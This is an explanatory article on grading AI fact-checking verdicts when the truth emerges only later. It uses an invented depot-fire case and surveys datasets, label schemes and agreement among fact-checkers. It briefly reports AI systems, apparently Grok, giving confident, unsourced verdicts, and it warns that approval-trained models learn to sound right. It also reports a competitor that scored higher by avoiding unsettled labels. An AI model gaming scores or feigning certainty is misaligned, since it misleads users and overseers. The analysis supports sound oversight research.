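# Evaluating AI verdicts on claims whose ground truth arrives only later

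## Why a verdict on news is hard to check when it is given

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing a judgment on it. Journalists do this at outlets such as PolitiFact and Snopes. On the social network X, volunteers do it through Community Notes, writing short corrections that appear under a post once other users with differing rating histories agree that they help. AI systems now check claims too. Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag the platform's assistant, Grok, and ask "is this true?" Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025 (cited in Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*).

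To evaluate a system that judges claims, someone has to compare its verdicts with the right answers. That takes a minute for a claim about the height of a mountain, but it is harder for news, because nobody may know the right answer on the day a story breaks. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) observe in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* that early reports of accidents, scientific breakthroughs and health warnings often come with speculative or wrong claims. The right answer may emerge within hours, after a year or never.

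### A fire at a bus depot

In an invented case, a fire destroys the bus depot in the town of Verrow early on 4 March. The depot houses both diesel and electric buses. At 8:10 a resident posts, "An electric bus battery started the depot fire." This moment is the claim time, when someone made the claim and people first wanted a verdict on it. No investigator has yet entered the building. At 8:15 a reader asks two AI systems whether the claim is true. One answers "true" and points to battery fires in other cities, while the other answers "unverified".

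On 5 March a fact-checking site publishes the first professional check and rates the claim false, because a fire service spokesman has told reporters that the blaze began at the diesel pumps. A week later the fire service withdraws the statement, because the spokesman had relied on a witness who reached the scene twenty minutes after the first alarm. The site changes its rating to unverified only on 20 March. On 14 November the national accident investigator publishes its report, which traces the fire to a failed cell in the battery of a bus on charge in bay six. The site changes its rating again, to true, and nobody who knows the case disputes it afterwards.

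A verdict is a system's or a person's judgment on the claim. It may be a category, such as true, false or unverified, or a probability, such as a 40% chance that a battery started the fire. An evaluation marks a verdict right or wrong by comparing it with a reference label, and the depot claim has several possible reference labels. Its final label, based on everything that came out later, is "true". An evidence-bound label is the verdict that the evidence available at a stated date supported, so it can change from one date to the next.

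| Date | What became public | Site's published label | Evidence-bound label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The post | none | unverified | true |
| 5 March | Spokesman points to the diesel pumps | false | false | true |
| 12 March | Fire service withdraws the statement | false | unverified | true |
| 20 March | Nothing new | unverified | unverified | true |
| 14 November | Investigator's report | true | true | true |

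If an evaluator grades the two AI systems against the final label, the one that said "true" at 8:15 passes, even though it based that verdict only on fires elsewhere, and the cautious one fails. Grading against the evidence-bound label for 4 March reverses both results. The site's verdict of "false" followed the best evidence publicly available on 5 March but was wrong about the fire.

Fact-checkers and researchers use both kinds of label. PolitiFact's rulings are evidence-bound by policy. Adair (2013) writes in *Principles of PolitiFact* that they rest on when a statement was made and "on the information available at that time". *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models detect fake news, gives each claim two labels. One is fixed and records what the claim turned out to be. The other is dated and depends on whether the evidence published by its date would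 let a human expert judge the claim correctly.

### Whether waiting helps

The depot claim was hard to check because the evidence was under the rubble. Other claims are hard to check for other reasons, and whether waiting helps depends on the reason.

Some claims concern events that have not happened yet. Nobody can check in March whether "The depot will reopen by 1 June" is true, but anyone can on 1 June. Waiting solves the problem if the claim specifies what has to happen and by when. The rules in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), a study of what companies promised when they first sold shares to the public, make this condition explicit. They forbid labelling a promise "not delivered" before its deadline passes, and they put promises that lack a clear outside test in a separate class, "aspirational". "The new depot will make Verrow proud" would belong in that class, since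 waiting would not make it checkable.

In other cases the event is over and evidence exists, but the public cannot see it. This was true of the depot claim from March to November, and it is true of a rumour that a cabinet voted in private to dismiss a minister. Waiting helps if the evidence comes out. Accident investigators normally publish their findings, but a cabinet may keep its minutes closed for decades. In the meantime, the lack of public evidence proves little. Under the rules of *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, missing evidence does not by itself establish that a company failed to deliver, and the same caution suits a post that no newspaper has confirmed within a few hours.

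A short wait can settle many ambiguous claims. Xu and colleagues had a language model write 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025, a third of them deliberately ambiguous, and human annotators then checked the labels against the evidence available at three dates. With evidence from at least three days before the event, 3,698 claims counted as ambiguous. The number fell to 1,598 by the day of the headline and 1,489 three days later, close to the 1,473 that the model had written to be ambiguous. These figures overstate how much a short wait helps in general, because the model composed the claims from coverage that ran to three days after the event. Nearly everything in them could be expected to settle by then, whereas the depot claim would have taken eight months longer.

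Now suppose the town publishes all its maintenance records, and a councillor says, "The town ignored warnings about the chargers." The records show two warnings. The town responded to one with a repair four months late and refused to act on the other because of cost. One careful checker rates the statement true and another rates it half true. They have read the same documents but disagree about what "ignored" means. PolitiFact allows for this; Adair writes that "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim", and the three professionals who rated posts for Renault and colleagues agreed only 59.3% of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and "fuzzy" when they lack clear criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree. Waiting does not make a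 fuzzy claim crisp. Another document might narrow the gap between the two checkers, but it would not settle what "ignored" means.

Decisive evidence will never arrive for some claims. One example is "The night watchman was asleep when the fire started," if he was alone and died in the fire, and the cameras burned with the building. The claim has no final label that anyone could defend, but its evidence-bound label is "unverified" on every date.

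When a verdict is given, an evaluator often cannot tell whether the evidence is still hidden or does not exist. If the fire had melted the battery in bay six beyond analysis, the investigator would have reported the cause as undetermined, and the claim of 4 March would have remained unresolved, like the question of whether the watchman slept. Nothing visible that morning showed whether the battery could still be analyzed. Anyone who plans to wait for final labels therefore does not know how many will arrive, or whether the claims that get labels will resemble those that do not.

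### Verifying and forecasting

The ground truth of a forecast is also unknown until later, which is why Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, look for ways to test forecasting systems immediately. A verdict on breaking news can, to some extent, be treated as a forecast.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) distinguishes forecasting from resolution, the step at which someone declares how a question came out. Forecasting is probabilistic reasoning about uncertain future events, while resolution means establishing whether a past event occurred, which Kota places closer to fact verification. Checking the depot claim is also closer to verification, because the cause of the fire was already a fact at 8:10 on 4 March. Somebody may have known it, and a better search might have turned up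 a charging log or an eyewitness, but no search that morning could have found the date on which the depot would reopen. Calling a present claim "unverified" is therefore informative, since it means that the evidence so far falls short. Every future event is unverified, so a forecaster should give the reader a probability. A forecasting question also usually has a deadline and a source that its writer chose carefully, whereas a news claim is worded however the poster happened to put it.

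In both cases, the person asking gets the verdict before the answer is known. A probability can express how sure the system is, and a system that has seen later coverage will look better than it is. In their instructions to models, Chen and colleagues asked for the "plausibility" of a news item because the word allows for current and future events on which direct evidence may be unavailable. With that wording, models judged recent and future events better than when the instructions said "factuality", but they judged past events worse.

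An evaluator can also convert a present claim into a forecast. Someone could have asked on 4 March, "Will the official report name a battery as the cause?", and the answer was known on 14 November. However, this forecast is about the report rather than the fire. Investigators make mistakes, and if the report named no cause, the answer to the forecast would be "no" while the claim about the fire remained unresolved.

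### Deciding before the answer comes

The people who rely on these verdicts cannot wait until November to make their decisions. The reader at 8:15 has to decide whether to pass the post on, the platform whether to show the AI system's reply and with what warning, and the developer whether to reward or correct a verdict of "true" given on such thin evidence. All of them must decide how far to trust a system before anyone can check its answer, so news verification is a problem of oversight as much as accuracy.

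The gap in time is easy to measure on X. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Grok replied within a median of 2.68 minutes. The first Community Note came a median of 10 hours after the post. The public can see a note only once raters find it helpful, and the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. Among posts that eventually got a helpful note, 85.7% had drawn a question to Grok before the note was visible.

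Wack and Warren followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and by the autumn only 3.3% of them carried a displayed Community Note. X's rules also bar the display of notes that confirm a post, yet Grok judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a plain true or false verdict. Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered, and just 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source that readers could check.

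For developers, the delay matters most in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that its recent successes in mathematics and programming depend on checks a computer can run at once. They tried to train a model without such checks by having it predict events whose outcomes were already known, days to several weeks ahead, using only news from before each prediction date. On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with live events in *FutureWorld*. Their system stores a day's predictions, looks up the outcomes the following evening, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

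Late outcomes can therefore be used for training, but they improve only the next version of the model. A platform that must decide on 4 March what to do with an answer cannot use a reward that arrives on 14 November. Both methods also favour claims that can be settled quickly or with confidence. Han and colleagues use only questions that they expect to be resolved the next day, and do not score those that remain unresolved. Turtel and colleagues discard events whose outcome their resolver, a separate language model, cannot establish with high confidence. A next-day scheme would have excluded the depot claim, which stayed in doubt for eight months, and both methods would exclude the claim about the watchman's sleep.

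A developer who doesn't want to wait for the outcome could instead reward whatever human raters find convincing at the time. Bowkis and colleagues, who write about handing AI safety research over to AI systems, warn that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same argument applies to news, because a system rewarded for sounding well informed before the outcome is known will learn to sound that way whether or not its verdicts are correct.

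The general problem is called scalable oversight, and it concerns how a weaker or less informed overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it as the ability to supply reliable labels, reward signals or critiques in a way that still works once models reach and exceed broadly human-level performance. They studied it using a design by Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge their success only at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known.

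Most experiments in the field rely on known answers, because researchers cannot otherwise measure how often the overseer was right. This is also true of debate experiments, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) prepared 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which the researchers could measure only because they knew which statements were true.

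A sandwiching experiment needs somebody who knows better than the model, and on the morning of 4 March nobody did. Even a fire engineer with twenty years' experience was in no better position than the reader, because the overseer lacked information more than skill. The investigator's report in November can replace the experts who check the answers at the end of such an experiment. Researchers can store the March verdicts and mark them when the report appears, or they can take old claims that already have labels and hide from the system everything published after the claims were made. The second method is much quicker. Chen and colleagues note that builders of fake-news datasets have commonly taken their labels from the archives of fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes.

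## How fact-check datasets get their labels

The easiest way to get a reference label is to copy it from a fact-checking archive. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built a dataset called LIAR from 12,836 short PolitiFact statements, most of them dating from 2007 to 2016. It keeps PolitiFact's six ratings: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. A PolitiFact editor chose each rating and backed it with a written analysis and links to documents. Wang then read a random sample of the analyses and agreed with the ratings at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This figure probably overstates how reliable the ratings are, because Wang had read PolitiFact's reasoning, and a second reporter starting from nothing might have chosen different ratings. Wang lists the speaker, party and venue among the details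 supplied with each statement, but no date, so a user of LIAR cannot tell what evidence existed when the editor ruled.

*MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) copied labels on a larger scale, collecting 34,918 claims from 26 English-language sites. The sites used 165 different labels, including "misattributed", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!". Augenstein and colleagues left the labels as they were because the sites' guidelines did not always make clear how one scale translated into another. They ran no agreement test, but they found 202 duplicate claims, 69 of them with conflicting labels, mostly because two sites had expressed much the same judgment in different words. MultiFC gives the dates of the claim and the fact-check where the site published them. As evidence, it includes the top ten Google results for the wording of each claim, though the journalists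 who set the labels had not worked from those results.

A copied label depends on when it was copied. Someone copying the depot claim's label from the fact-checking site would have recorded "false" on 10 March, "unverified" on 1 April, and "true" in December.

### Annotators in place of journalists

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed body of evidence, a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators turned sentences from it into claims and altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then used the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles to label each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info". On a sample of 7,506 claims that five people each labelled, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.68. Every label is a judgement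 against the same evidence, so in effect they all date from June 2017. "Not enough info" means that annotators could not settle the claim from Wikipedia, whatever the truth was.

Nobody had made FEVER's claims in public, so in *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) wanted the same control over evidence with real claims. They began with 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. For each claim, one annotator reads the article, rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and notes its date and the fact-checker's verdict. A second annotator also reads the article, breaks its reasoning into questions and answers them from documents on the web, with the help of a search tool set to return only pages older than the claim. This annotator then picks one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.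 The fourth label covers both claims on which sources disagree and true claims that mislead by leaving something out. A third annotator, who sees the questions and answers but not the article, also picks a label. If the two labels differ, new annotators repeat the second and third annotators' work, and if they also disagree, the claim is discarded.

The final label in AVeriTeC can contradict the fact-checker's verdict. Many organisations rate a claim false when they have merely found nothing to support it, and AVeriTeC's guidelines tell annotators to mark such claims "not enough evidence". This brings its labels close to what the evidence supported when the claim was made, though hindsight still affects them. The second annotator knows how the story ended, and therefore what to ask. Someone working from the final article on the Verrow fire would ask about the battery in bay six, which no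 reader would have thought of on the morning of 4 March. When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their protection against later evidence approximate.

The two sets of guidelines also differ on how much to infer from missing evidence, which often decides the label for breaking news. Both use the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as an example. In FEVER, a sentence calling her a Colombian singer is not enough to refute it, since people can hold two citizenships. AVeriTeC's annotators may refute it, because so much is known about her that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. They should be more careful with the claim that Kenya's Covid curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because records of an earlier one might not be online.

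To measure agreement, a second set of annotators redid the questions, answers and labels for 100 AVeriTeC claims. Kappa was 0.619 or 0.503, depending on the estimate of chance agreement. The higher figure is based on the assumption that guesses would spread evenly over the four labels, so two people would agree 25% of the time by luck. It implies that the two sets of annotators gave the same label to about 71% of the claims. The lower figure accounts for most claims in the set being refuted, which makes lucky agreement more common.

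### Old labels with new evidence

Relabelling thousands of claims takes a lot of work, and *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) avoids it. Its dataset, QuanTemp++, reuses 15,514 labelled claims about quantities and dates that *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gathered from 45 fact-checking organisations. *QuanTemp* converted each organisation's rating to true, false or conflicting, and left out claims with a missing or unclear rating.

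QuanTemp++ supplies new evidence for these claims. A language model reads the fact-checker's article and writes searches the fact-checker might have run. The searches cover only pages dated before the claim, and a filter removes more than 150 fact-checking sites. This produced about 165,700 pieces of evidence. Three researchers rated the searches and evidence for 50 claims on completeness, redundancy and relevance, with Fleiss' kappas between 0.40 and 0.67. They did not re-examine the labels.

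A label in QuanTemp++ can therefore rest on anything the journalist found before publishing the fact-check, while the system under test is given only evidence that was public before the claim. This difference hardly matters for a claim about unemployment in 2015. For the depot claim, the dataset would pair the label "true" with evidence from before 8:10 on 4 March. A system that detected the gap could not report it, because the dataset has no label for insufficient evidence.

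### False news made to order

Chen and colleagues created their own false items instead of using fact-checkers' ratings. They took 431 stories that NBC News had published between 1 and 13 March 2024 and labelled them true, assuming that NBC is reliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each story in rounds, producing eight versions per round, under an instruction to "introduce some believable factual errors". The same model, with a different prompt, judged ten times whether each version contradicted the original. A version went forward only if more than eight of these judgments found a contradiction and it kept over 60% of the original wording. A detector, also built on GPT-4o but supplied with related news articles, scored the remaining versions for plausibility. The next round started from the most plausible version and the detector's explanation of what had looked wrong with it.

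In one example, the original story was about Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests. An early rewrite moved the election to Saudi Arabia, which the detector flagged because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the rewrite had moved the election back to Iran but changed its date and the cause of the protests, and the detector's score had risen from about 2 to 9 out of 10.

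After the last round, Chen and colleagues read every pair and removed 29 in which the rewrite did not contradict the original. That left 402 true and 402 false items. When they checked 100 items themselves, in shuffled order with the labels hidden and Google available, they scored 99%.

No set of real claims comes near that. The difference arises because this method produces no unsettled cases. Each item is either what NBC printed or a version that contradicts it, and the label "false" means only that the item conflicts with NBC's story. If NBC had reported the Verrow spokesman's statement on 5 March, the dataset would have included a story blaming the diesel pumps as true and a rewrite blaming a battery as false.

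### Merging and dropping labels

Researchers often reduce a dataset's labels to two before they test a system, but they divide the labels differently. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts PolitiFact's "half true" as true, which makes 56% of LIAR true. At least 2,063 of LIAR's statements, about 16%, are rated half true, so counting them as false would lower the true share to 40% or less. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), Saju, Bleier and colleagues counted "half true" as false when they reduced the labels on 61,514 claims in 30 languages to two. For MultiFC, *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) treats "True" as support and every other label as refutation, so, taken literally, its rule counts a claim that a site rated "correct" as refuted.

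With two labels, a politician who rounds a figure up too far can end up in the same class as one who invents a riot. A cautious answer also becomes impossible to reward. Results for a system called InFact show how much the choice can do to a score. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *InFact*, describe how it uses GPT-4o to pose ten questions about a claim, look for answers in a supplied collection of web pages and reach a verdict. It beat 20 other teams in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC. Rothermel and colleagues published a count of its verdicts on the 500 claims of the development set, the part of AVeriTeC that developers use for tuning, broken down by the reference label. The same 500 answers can then be scored under several rules:

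| Scoring rule | Claims scored | InFact's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four labels | 500 | 72.4% | 61.0% |
| "Refuted" against everything else | 500 | 78.8% | 61.0% |
| Leave out claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting" | 427 | 80.6% | 71.4% |
| "Supported" against everything else | 500 | 85.4% | 75.6% |
| Leave out those claims, and also any claim to which InFact gave one of those two labels | 387 | 88.9% | 71.6% |

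InFact's accuracy rises by more than 16 points from the first row to the last, even though the system is the same. Under the "supported" rule, it scores 13 points higher than with four labels, but its lead over a program that always gives the same answer shrinks from 11.4 points to 9.8.

Leaving out the unsettled claims hides how a system handles claims that can't be settled yet, which is what matters most on the morning of a fire. Annotators marked 35 of the 500 claims "not enough evidence". InFact labelled 16 of these refuted and 9 supported, and gave the right label to only 8. The 38 claims labelled "conflicting" are harder to interpret, because some of them are true but misleading, and later evidence would not change their label.

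Developers have little incentive to improve on this. A system that never uses the two unsettled labels can score 85.4% on the development set, because supported and refuted claims make up that share of it. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports that Papelo's developers, who also entered the competition, instructed their final system not to use those labels, and that their best version with all four labels was less accurate.

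Leaving out a system's own refusals similarly inflates its measured accuracy. Saju and colleagues allowed models to answer "no verdict", and GPT-4o did so for 43% of claims. They report its accuracy as 73.3%, the highest of five models. That figure must cover only the claims on which it gave a verdict, because a model that declines 43% of claims can get at most 57% of all claims right. Over all claims, GPT-4o was right about 42% of the time.

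### Which claims get checked

Giving every claim the same label scores well because the classes are uneven. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61.0% of claims are refuted, 24.4% supported, 7.6% conflicting and 7.0% short of evidence. Putta and colleagues list scores of 46.8%, 52.0% and 53.2% for three language models that judged these claims without evidence, all lower than the 61.0% from always answering "refuted". On the QuanTemp++ test set, always answering "false" is right 57.0% of the time. A model that V and colleagues trained on the wording of the claims alone reached 63.2%, and adding evidence raised this only to 65.3%.

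The older datasets have more evenly distributed labels. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of its three labels, so giving the same answer every time scores 33%. In LIAR, the most common of the six ratings covers 20.8% of the test set. Wang's best model scored 27.4%, and the best later result reported in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) for the same task was 34.5%. Many researchers report macro-F1 to account for uneven classes. For each label, F1 combines how often the system was right when it used the label with the share of claims with that label that it identified. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average across labels. Answering "refuted" for every claim in AVeriTeC's development set would give a macro-F1 of only about 0.19.

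The imbalance begins with journalists, who tend to pick false or misleading claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note this tendency and tried to compensate by taking every claim that fact-checkers had marked true in the period the dataset covers and only a random selection of the others, but most of the dataset was still labelled refuted. Chen and colleagues observe that fact-checking sites also favour popular, high-profile claims, which are more likely to appear in language models' training data. To publish a rating, journalists also need a claim that evidence can settle.

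Dataset builders then filter again. Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed predictions, opinions, claims that depend on images or video, and claims their annotators could not agree on. Saju and colleagues used language models to remove claims whose text gave too little information to assess, which cut one of their two sources from 43,483 claims to 33,430. Any of these stages could remove a claim like the one about the sleeping watchman.

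People put a different mix of claims to AI systems. In Wack and Warren's sample, about half of Grok's plain verdicts were "true". The mix affects how far a reader should trust a given verdict. Excluding unsettled claims and answers, InFact's "supported" verdicts were right 79% of the time on AVeriTeC's development set, and its "refuted" verdicts 93%. If it made errors at the same rates on equal numbers of true and false claims, these figures would be about 90% and 84%. A platform with that even mix that took its trust levels from AVeriTeC would trust the system too little when it confirmed a post and too much when it rejected one.

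### Errors that may belong to the label

InFact's verdict differed from the reference label on 138 of the 500 development claims. Rothermel and colleagues examined 20 of these cases and concluded that in more than half, the label was at least debatable or InFact had produced a valid alternative. Only six were clearly the system's fault. One claim was that Nate McMurray had voted to raise taxes as town supervisor of Grand Island, Nebraska. The label was "supported", but McMurray served in Grand Island, New York. Another claim was that *Scientific American* had warned that 5G was unsafe. The annotators had investigated whether 5G was safe rather than whether the magazine had issued the warning.

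Mistakes like these are easy to verify and show that some of the labels are wrong, but not how many. Twenty cases are a small sample, and the people who judged them had built the system and knew which answer was its own. They also looked only at disagreements. Some of the 362 answers that matched the label may have matched a wrong one, so correcting the score would require checking those too. A debatable label is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because the annotators' answer can be defended as well as InFact's. Hindsight may also have helped InFact, since GPT-4o's training data ran into 2023, after all of these claims, while the annotators were supposed to rely on evidence from before each claim.

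Still, the finding is consistent with the agreement test, in which a second set of annotators reproduced about 71% of AVeriTeC's labels. InFact matched 72.4%, and Putta and colleagues report 76.4% for their own system, ClaimCheck. At that level, a lead of a few points may come just as easily from predicting the annotators' labels better as from checking facts better. Rothermel and colleagues suspect that the faulty labels come from using laypeople as annotators. Schlichtkrull and colleagues hired their 25 annotators through Appen, a data-labelling company, and chose the question-and-answer format partly because people without journalism training could work with it.

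## How far professional fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers also disagree, so replacing lay annotators with journalists would not eliminate doubtful labels. Their disagreement is hard to measure because two organisations seldom check the same claim. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 113,762 distinct claims that 39 organisations had checked in English since 1995. Only 2,977 of these claims (2.6%) were checked by more than one organisation, and they were generally popular ones. Any comparison of published ratings therefore covers a small and unusual part of fact-checkers' work.

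### Comparing published ratings

In *Checking How Fact-checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Fact Checker column of *The Washington Post*, which grades misleading statements from one to four "Pinocchios". Two readers went through the titles of 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 *Post* articles about statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election, and found 77 statements that both outlets had checked. The outlets gave the same rating to 49 of these, or 64%, and similar ratings to another 22. They mostly agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but agreed less often on statements in the middle of the scale.

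A preliminary version of the study drew attention in 2017 by reporting that 14 of 70 statements received "two completely opposite ratings". The journalism institute Poynter (2017) checked the tables and found no statement that one outlet had called true and the other false. The opposites appeared only because Lim had split each five-step scale in two, with "half true" and two Pinocchios on the accurate side. In four cases PolitiFact had said "mostly false" and the *Post* had given two Pinocchios, which are neighbouring ratings on opposite sides of the split.

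Glenn Kessler of the *Post* told Poynter that the study missed the "fuzzy line between Two [Pinocchios] and Three". PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, called the matching of the two scales "overly rigid", because one Pinocchio could mean either "mostly true" or "half true", and two could mean "half true" or "mostly false". Her objection also weakens the later figure of 49 in 77, because without a fixed conversion between the scales, nobody can say exactly how many ratings were the same. Michelle Amazeen, a communications scholar, had avoided the problem by treating all degrees of inaccuracy alike, and found much higher agreement on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns.

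Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, chose two sites with more similar scales, Snopes and PolitiFact, and let a program do the matching. It compared the wording of 11,639 Snopes claims with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022, and found a partner for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two sites had given the same rating in 521 pairs, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

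| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer ratings, such as "miscaptioned" or "scam" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

Two claims about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 show how a false match can look like a disagreement. Snopes rated "true" the claim that five people died during the riot. PolitiFact rated "false" the claim that only one person died that day. The program paired the claims because they share most of their words, but the ratings are consistent.

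Other ratings differ because they were made at different times. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false in an article that cited the Snopes check. Both ratings may have been right given the evidence available at the time, just as "false" on 5 March and "unverified" on 12 March were both right for the depot fire.

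The only contradiction was over a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "mostly true", while PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim "mostly false".

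The figure of one contradiction in 749 pairs of Snopes and PolitiFact ratings overstates how well the ratings agree when used as labels. Both sites said that members of Congress did not get a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because office budgets had gone up. Dataset builders copy the rating without the explanation, so this pair would count as a disagreement. Even after Lee and colleagues merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", the sites matched on only 74.2% of the pairs.

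Lee and colleagues also read only the pairs whose ratings differed, and found 57 false matches among them. When they tested the program on Lim's hand-matched statements, a quarter of the pairs it proposed were wrong. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches, so perhaps 130 more remain among the pairs with identical ratings, since two unrelated rumours can easily both be rated "false". Removing all 187 would leave 391 identical ratings in 562 pairs, which is still about 70%, so false matches affect the raw figure less than the adjusted one.

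Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, measured agreement on what to check separately from agreement on the verdict. They took 513 statements Donald Trump made as president that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. Two of the researchers then searched for each one in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading statements by Trump, matching them by shared phrases, topic and dates within three days of each other, and found 77.4% of them. Where both outlets had graded a statement, the grades correlated at 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on the statements PolitiFact called "pants on fire", but those it called "half true" received Pinocchios in no clear pattern.

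Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but much of that follows from the study's design. The *Post*'s database held only statements that the *Post* had judged false or misleading, so any statement found there counted as agreement. If the *Post* had checked a statement and found it true, the researchers would have recorded it as missing. Two smaller tests are more informative. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true", a search for the same wording found one in the *Post*'s database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, with no disagreement over whether they were true.

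### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these include lucky matches, which Cohen's kappa discounts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave ratings in their usual proportions without looking at the claims. Suppose two checkers rate the same claims, and each calls 90% of them false and 10% true. By chance, both would say "false" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "true" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

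The checkers both call 165 claims false and 5 true, and they split on the other 30. Each checker calls 20 claims true, but the other agrees on only 5 of them. An evaluator could therefore rely on their "false" labels but could hardly use their "true" ones. If each had called half the claims false, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Wack and Warren, using data from Altuncu and colleagues, put the share of "true" verdicts among professional fact-checks at 8.0%. When an archive is this lopsided, an evaluator may learn little from a high percentage of agreement about the claims that turn out to be true.

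Kappa has a weakness on graded scales because it treats a disagreement between "half true" and "mostly true" the same as one between "true" and "false". A correlation takes the size of a disagreement into account, but it ignores a constant difference in strictness. If one checker were always one step harsher than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly even though they never gave a claim the same rating.

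### Several checkers on the same material

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by hiring fact-checkers and giving them all the same items. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three experienced professionals independently research 207 articles. The articles came from Facebook, whose software had favoured items that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be misleading. All three checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38.

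The 49.3% is not directly comparable with Lim's 64%, because three people have more opportunities to differ than two. Comparing the checkers in pairs is fairer. All three pairs match on a unanimous article, and one pair in three matches on a two-to-one split, so the average pair agreed on 49.3% + 42.0%/3, or 63.3%, which is almost the same as Lim's rate. Lelo's study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election, as summarised by Altuncu and colleagues, found agreed verdicts in 97 of 142 overlapping checks, or 68%. Including Lee and colleagues' 70%, all four comparisons fall between 63% and 70%, although they used different scales and ways of matching.

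The kappas are also closer than they first appear. Allen and colleagues cite a kappa as low as 0.47 from an earlier comparison of well-known fact-checking organisations. Lim's 49 matches in 77 would give the same kappa if chance agreement were about 31%, which is reasonable for a five-step scale.

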